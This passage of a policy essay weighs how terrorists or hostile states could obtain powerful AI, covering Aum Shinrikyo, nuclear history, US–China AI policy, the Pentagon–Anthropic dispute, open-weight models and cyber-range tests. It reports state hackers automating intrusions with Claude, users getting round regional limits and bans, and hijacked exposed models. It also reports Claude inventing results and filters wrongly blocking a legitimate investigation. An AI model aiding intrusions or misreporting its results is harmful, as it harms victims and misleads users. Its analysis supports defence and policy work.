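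Most of what is known about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. In 1990 the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin near targets that included the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and in 1993 it tried to spread anthrax. These attacks do not seem to have made anyone ill, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves were unharmed.

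Bleek thinks the cult would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had solved its first problem. The head of the programme had trained in virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig stressing that biological work needs a "hands-on feel" that written instructions cannot give. Asahara concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

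The cult was also badly managed. Its members researched earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space, and often lost interest in a project when it became difficult. When the police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992.

Aum Shinrikyo had more success with sarin, a nerve agent. In June 1994 it attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto where judges in a case against it lived. Seven people died soon afterwards, an eighth died in 2008, and hundreds were injured. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Jean Pascal Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured.

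The police could have stopped the cult earlier. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings during the anthrax work. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Bleek's main lesson is that a failed attack may be a warning of a more successful one, because the cult kept trying and got bolder each time it went unpunished.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says that the Tokyo attack helped persuade several prominent Americans that terrorists would cause mass casualties with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years. About 25 years later, no terrorist group had killed thousands of people with such a weapon.

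Aum's record suggests that money and determination cannot easily replace skill, which makes it look even less likely that terrorists would build the first powerful AI. But Aum was only one group, and it was unusually inept. It also had to make its own weapons, whereas a group that stole a finished AI could skip most of the work Aum failed at.

### Four years with the only bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union or stop it from building its own. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for disarmament, wanted the United States to threaten war. President Truman's government instead proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. Truman was only "half persuaded" that the bomb threatened humanity's existence, according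 to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a study of these debates.

The United States held back partly because its nuclear monopoly, though a large advantage, was not decisive. It had only 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a military study concluded that attacking 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army might have overrun western Europe in response.

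The case disproves the claim that a first holder will always attack. It is much weaker evidence about what a government would do if it could disarm its rivals with little effort or risk. It also provides little evidence about dictatorships, since nobody knows what Stalin would have done with the only bomb.

In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb until mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month, ending the American monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them, had told them in detail how the American plutonium bomb worked.

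### Arms control between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union later limited their competition while remaining adversaries. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) traces the reasoning to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that nuclear enemies could, out of self-interest, use treaties and informal cooperation to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for.

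In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their missile defences and some of their long-range missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors watch. The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in the 2020s.

Treaties were only partly responsible for the cuts in nuclear arsenals, because the deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending and both sides had less to fear. The progress has not lasted. In *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, Alexey Arbatov and Miller, a Russian and an American writing independently, both describe the rise and decline of nuclear arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute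 (UNIDIR), warns that new nuclear arms races would bring back Cold War dangers such as inadvertent use.

The nuclear treaties worked much better than the ban on biological weapons. Missiles and their launchers were large enough for satellites to count, and from 1987 inspectors could check on site. The Soviet Union could hide its biological programme inside ordinary-looking research institutes. An AI agreement would be closer to the nuclear case if it covered only giant data centres, and closer to the biological one if it covered the research done inside them.

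### How AI differs from these weapons

Ord warns against using the history of the atomic bomb as a guide to AI. In 2022, he hoped that the AI race would be less intense because the world was not on the brink of total war and private companies were doing much of the work. Governments have since taken much more interest in AI, but the companies still matter. A government that gave up a missile lost only a weapon, while a limit on AI could also cost companies a great deal of money.

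Powerful AI could also spread faster than the bomb. The United States needed four years to go from 2 atomic bombs to about 170, because its factories had to make the material for each one. Whoever had the first powerful AI could run as many copies as their chips allowed, which might make their monopoly more useful than the American one under Truman. The monopoly might also be shorter, because someone who copied the AI's weights would have the finished system, while Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only designs.

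*Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Katja Grace, 2023) argues that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. In an ordinary arms race, a country that stops loses the war, and one that gets far enough ahead can win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing could be a losing move even for a selfish country. Grace compares the competitors to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because somebody else might.

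Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that developers who are hurrying to build AI are not necessarily competing for something worth winning, just as chess champions who play each other hard are not necessarily in a tournament. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that people who fear a dangerous machine can try to prevent anyone from building it, instead of building their own first.

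Her argument depends on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence. If they could reliably control it, the first to have one might win, and the usual reasons for an arms race would apply again. If a government expected a more careless rival to race ahead, the thin-ice situation would become another trust dilemma.

Belfield and Ruhl's *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) lists the AI race alongside supposed new races in space, cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles. They accept that China and Russia are real threats, but worry about what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls "suboptimal arming", in which a state's build-up is poorly matched to the dangers it faces. They want policymakers to examine each claim of a race dispassionately and to remember the biases that make such claims persuasive. In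 1958, that would have meant waiting for photographs of Soviet launch sites before deciding how many missiles to build.

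## What armed forces and governments are doing with present AI

Satellite photographs cannot show whether a government is racing to build AGI, though they eventually settled the argument about Soviet missiles. The evidence has to come from what governments say, what they fund, what their forces already use and what they have bound themselves to do. Speeches are the weakest evidence because they require almost no money or risk. Budgets and deployments are stronger because they use up money and put soldiers' lives at stake. A treaty or law is stronger still if a government would suffer for breaking it.

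On this evidence, the United States and China are racing in military AI. The race for AGI is mainly between companies, which governments encourage, protect and buy from. Neither government has announced an AGI project of its own.

### American plans and budgets

In 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, which is still the clearest official call for a race to build it. The commission asked Congress to give the government long-term contracting powers and money to support AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and asked the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority when allocating scarce supplies. But the commission can only advise, and the government later adopted plans with different aims.

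The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 measures, most of them meant to speed up construction, remove regulation and sell American technology abroad. TIME found that it does not mention AGI. It urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and to arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. Such access could help a government that has no AI project of its own become the first to control powerful AI. The plan also calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

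In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Energy Department must connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories and use them to train scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses. The mission is meant to speed up science, in fields that include fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and computer chips. The following month, the department announced more than $320 million for related work, a tiny sum compared with what the leading companies spend on data centres.

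Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It is the best evidence of a race in the strict sense, in which competitors accept some loss of safety in order to be first. The strategy describes military AI as a race that speed will win, and says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for the newest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of their public release, far less time than certification has sometimes taken. The strategy is an instruction, so it does not show how much testing officials have dropped.

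The budgets also show that the Pentagon is mostly buying drones and other uncrewed machines, and is a fairly small customer of the companies trying to build AGI. It asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 financial year. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded contracts of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Even if it spent all $800 million, that would be about 6% of the request for autonomous systems.

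American official language has become harder to interpret since 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the order covers official correspondence and documents that are not laws. A federal "super intelligence" policy may therefore concern only an ordinary chatbot.

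### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a rare public test of whether a company can decide how a military uses its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov. Its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

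In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and Hegseth's January strategy required similar wording in every AI contract. Such a clause can cover autonomous weapons, because American law does not ban them. Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

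Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. In a statement quoted by Nextgov, Anthropic called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

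Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, although the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban* reports that OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. xAI also signed in February, and Google and Microsoft signed within months.

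The Pentagon formally issued the designation in March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. A judge in California temporarily blocked the designation that month, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. An appeals court in Washington refused to do the same in April, according to China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026).

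Hegseth's original six-month deadline for removing Claude was 27 August, but a memo in March moved it to 2 September and another in April moved it to 29 September. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the April memo was almost identical to the March one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report any Anthropic products in their systems by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Contractors may have difficulty even finding them, because software companies often build on each other's products and a customer may not know that a program relies on Claude.

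Anthropic seemed to have won on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She noted that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could access Claude once it was running in a national security system, and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating immediately after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here".

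Her ruling covered only one of the two designations, so the purge continued. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. The July order to contractors therefore kept its legal basis. In November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still warning contractors, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), that using Anthropic's models exposed them to legal risk.

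The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before, including in military operations against Iran (BBC report, published by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court to refuse, Foretek reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

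Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two that, according to the facts in Lin's ruling, Anthropic had insisted on keeping.

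### Whether a developer can limit military use

Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used its model. Claude was part of Maven, which had grown into the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and the BBC's sources said staff used it throughout the dispute. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that Claude could summarise information but not fire a weapon. These accounts include no claim that the Pentagon broke either restriction, but Anthropic would have been unlikely to find out if it had.

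A developer could instead train its model to refuse certain tasks, which would be harder to ignore than a contract clause. The appeals court made this riskier for companies that want government work. Its majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that its motives did not matter. By that reasoning, a sincere safety restriction can count as a security risk if it might interfere with a military task.

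The developer can also refuse to sell, which keeps its own model out of uses it opposes but does little to keep similar technology away from the army if rivals will supply it. The Pentagon had several other suppliers within months. Replacing Claude still took more than seven months, and Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that such systems are not "just plug and play". The delay inconvenienced the Pentagon but gave Anthropic no control, because the army kept using Claude in the meantime.

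Anthropic says the exclusion that followed its refusal lost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, which Adevărul calls the largest sum any company had raised that way. A smaller developer that depended on government contracts might have given in.

The dispute might have gone differently if no rival had a comparable model. Anthropic would have had more bargaining power, but the government would have had a stronger reason to compel it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests officials were at least willing to consider compulsion. He did not carry out the threat, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can force a company to hand over a model without restrictions. The company that builds the first powerful AI could face the same demand, and Anthropic's experience suggests a contract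 would not protect it for long.

### What China is building

China's leaders have shown some interest in AGI. In 2017 the government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. The following month Beijing's city government published measures to support the same technology.

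Chinese companies' ambitions are easier to establish than the state's. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his company's goal, and the head of Alibaba has talked publicly about a path to superintelligence. The Chinese state has broad powers over both companies, so it could take over a successful private project even if it had never planned one. It has also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan (just over $8 billion), but funding the industry doesn't mean the state has ordered it to build superintelligence.

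Much of China's policy suggests priorities other than building superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and to bring adoption of new AI devices and agents above 90% by 2030. Officials who expected whoever built superintelligence first to gain a decisive advantage might instead have concentrated the country's scarce chips in a few laboratories.

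China's approach to chips also seems to suit a long competition more than a sprint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy with an American licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent is not a neutral source, because few orders also made American export policy look successful. China may also distrust foreign chips for security reasons, but a government that thought superintelligence was a year or two away would have a strong reason to buy them anyway.

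President Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that no country should develop AI as a "solo performance", and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries. Giving models away wins customers and influence, but a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage would not want its rivals to download its best system. China could, however, publish some models and keep better ones secret.

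Its regulators have also recently required safety tests, tools for tracing models and protection against loss of control, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026). Companies may not follow these rules, but a government trying to remove every delay would probably not have imposed them.

China's 2019 defence white paper described a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps forces find targets, make decisions and control uncrewed weapons. In September 2025 China's armed forces paraded uncrewed aircraft, underwater drones and four-legged robots through Beijing. The parade did not show whether these machines work in battle or choose their own targets. China does not publish how much of its defence budget goes to AI.

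This evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not visibly racing to be first to superintelligence. It rules out a large public effort more convincingly than a small secret one, and China could change its policy quickly because it already has the companies, engineers and data centres.

### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

The competition in autonomous weapons is furthest along in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and flown by a human pilot over a radio link. Both armies jam these links, so both have developed drones that can lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres without a pilot. A person usually still chooses the target. Better jamming makes autonomy more useful, and each side has to adapt quickly to the other's changes.

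But both armies also use drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, so a human pilot keeps control until impact. Commanders there have adopted autonomy where it solved a practical problem, and the competition became intense without requiring anyone to believe in AGI.

Russia also shows that a leader's statements about AI are weak evidence of a country's capability. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has no company that rivals the leading American or Chinese ones and has trouble buying advanced chips. It has added autonomous features to weapons but has not become a serious contender to build the first AGI.

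Attempts to restrict these weapons have produced no binding ban. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a non-binding United Nations General Assembly resolution to hold further talks on them. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

### Pledges of human control

Governments have been more willing to promise restraint over nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons, and both governments published the statement. Russia has made no comparable public commitment.

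The American-Chinese statement covers less than the earlier pledge. A president could order a launch because an AI warning system had falsely reported an attack, and this would still comply with the statement because a human made the decision. Neither pledge comes with inspections, and it would be hard to check what software a rival had put in its command bunkers. Few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so the promise is easy to keep and is weak evidence that either government would give up a military advantage it wanted.

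Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military actions. The second version is much narrower. Using a drone to pick out and kill one soldier involves a military decision but is hardly a major action, so under that version both countries could continue most of their work on autonomous weapons.

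The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which does not specifically mention military decisions. The two governments have not published a common text, so the evidence for the agreement is an American official's description of a conversation.

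The Shenzhen agreement is consistent with the government's punishment of Anthropic, which had refused to let its model wage war without human supervision, if the government objected to a company setting the limit. Officials still control the limit, however, and can change it.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both announcements. They match closely, except that the White House used the term "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government promised it "in November". This agreement is firmer evidence than the Shenzhen one because both sides have publicly committed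 to the same two steps.

Around 10 November, more than six weeks after the announcement, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Other US actions that month were less cooperative. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. At the summit, Trump said he would not allow any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on human control, and the two policies can coexist, much as American and Soviet leaders kept a hotline while building missiles. But companies must obey the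 chip restrictions, while the dialogue depends on goodwill.

A hotline is useful only if somebody in each capital knows that an incident has happened. Lee and Hedlin argue that AI companies in both countries currently don't give their governments the necessary information. No American federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million. Its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

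China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among several ministries and agencies and has no single specialist body like the American centre. A warning from Washington might therefore have to pass through several offices before it reached someone who understood it. AI agents can act within minutes, so in an emergency involving them the delay could make the channel nearly useless.

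### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with Trump that promises four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor is to assess both the monitoring and the team's checks. An independent committee of the board is to review the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

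Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement and does not seem to cover the rest of the industry. According to Lee and Hedlin, the accord also does not require companies to report incidents to regulators, so it does not supply the information that the channel with China needs. Its four layers address what a model might do by itself or help a criminal do, but do not limit what a government may do with a model it has bought.

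The accord could still reduce the pressure to cut safety work, because six leading competitors made the same promise at the same time. That depends on whether each company can tell if the others have kept it, and so on how much the auditors publish and how independent they are.

On 3 December officials met the companies and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. At the time of the meeting, a company could have signed the accord and attended without changing how it trained its models.

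## What terrorists and hostile states can obtain without building it

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to monitor their own models, but outsiders can still get a powerful AI without building one. They can rent or hijack access to somebody else's model, download a published one, train a copy on a leading model's answers, steal the weights, or find an employee who will help. A well-equipped state can try all five. For a terrorist group, renting or hijacking access and downloading a published model are by far the most realistic.

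### Paid and stolen access

The simplest route is to open an account with an AI company. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* lists this as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign of its kind, with 80–90% of the hackers' operations automated. People still made the main decisions. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

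Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it published too few technical details for others to check its account. If that account is right, a state with skilled hackers thought using a rented American model was worth the risk of discovery. But the hackers never controlled the model, and Anthropic could see what they were doing and closed their accounts.

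In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse it had stopped since December 2025. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, one user connected with Iran asked Claude to recommend targets among American naval forces, and also designed software for mass surveillance inside Iran. Three accounts aligned with a Chinese city's security service used Claude for surveillance, including of activists overseas.

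Five other cases involved working scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons, although Anthropic could not establish that any of them meant harm. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a grant application for work on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application called the researchers civilians, but the work was linked to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary that helped users get round Claude's regional restrictions, and Anthropic's filter blocked it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities.

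In another case, the filters blocked a researcher studying bird flu from using Anthropic's strongest models, but the researcher still exchanged thousands of messages with weaker ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Some or all of them may have been legitimate, because the same experiments can help scientists make vaccines.

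Some attackers use other people's AI models without permission, which leaves the owner with the bill and keeps the attackers anonymous. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). One group tried to use the decoy to plan and run break-ins. These attackers seem to have been criminals who wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but terrorists could use stolen access too.

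Filters, bans and regional restrictions all depend on a developer seeing the requests and recognising what they are for. The published cases are the ones Anthropic caught, so they cannot show how many it missed.

### Open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves. After releasing it, the developer can't see what people do with their copies, ban anyone or take the model back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

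More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to ban open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face needed such models after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk does not yet seem to cover open models.

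The danger a published model adds depends on how capable it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, was six to seven months behind on cyber skills in October.

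| Study | Skills compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, open models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cyber skills narrowed. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its October figure does not show that the gap has widened again. AISI counts from developers' release dates, so a company that has not released its best system has a longer lead than the table suggests. AISI also found that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and it does not know whether open models will match them as quickly.

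### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI measures how well models can attack without human help by testing them on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used this range to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

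*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

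The range is also easier than a real target. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of a target, whereas the best models did so on about 20. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

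A low price could partly make up for a model's lack of skill. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude, although repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

### Copying a model from its answers

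Developers of open models can catch up partly through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic competes with these companies, and no court has tested the accusation.

Distillation copies some skills better than others, which The Decoder suggests may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. One possible reason is that a copy learns only from the original model's answers, and closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking. If so, the filters that block attackers also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open models.

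Developers can look for suspicious accounts and limit what any customer can extract, but they cannot stop answering questions without giving up their business. A terrorist group would be unlikely to distil a leading model itself, because it would still need the chips and engineers to train the copy. But it would benefit if a company trained a copy and published it.

### Stealing the weights

By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because a good spy service would try to leave no trace and a company that noticed a theft might not disclose it.

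The confirmed leaks have involved less important models. In 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders.

The leading companies' defences would probably not stop a determined state. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that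 level 3 should keep out criminals and other non-state attackers but may not stop a sophisticated operation backed by a country such as China.

A terrorist group would therefore probably need a state to give it stolen weights, and a state that had stolen such a valuable system would have strong reasons not to share it.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that better protection would require them to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to the weights. She added that these measures could slow model development, which gives a company in a close race a reason to delay them. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more.

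### Help from an employee

An employee with access to the weights could save a thief much of this trouble. The best-documented insider case in AI involves designs rather than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year he had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI, while working with technology companies in China.

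Ding needed no unusual technical skill, because his job gave him access to the files. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict limits on access, records that nobody can secretly alter, and programmes to detect employees who may be a threat. They also want American intelligence agencies to test the companies' defences by attacking them. Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with tampering, but these measures would also make theft harder.

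### Why the followers matter more than the leader

A terrorist group is very unlikely to build the first powerful AI, so its opportunity depends on when someone else publishes a model good enough to help it, or lets one leak or be stolen.

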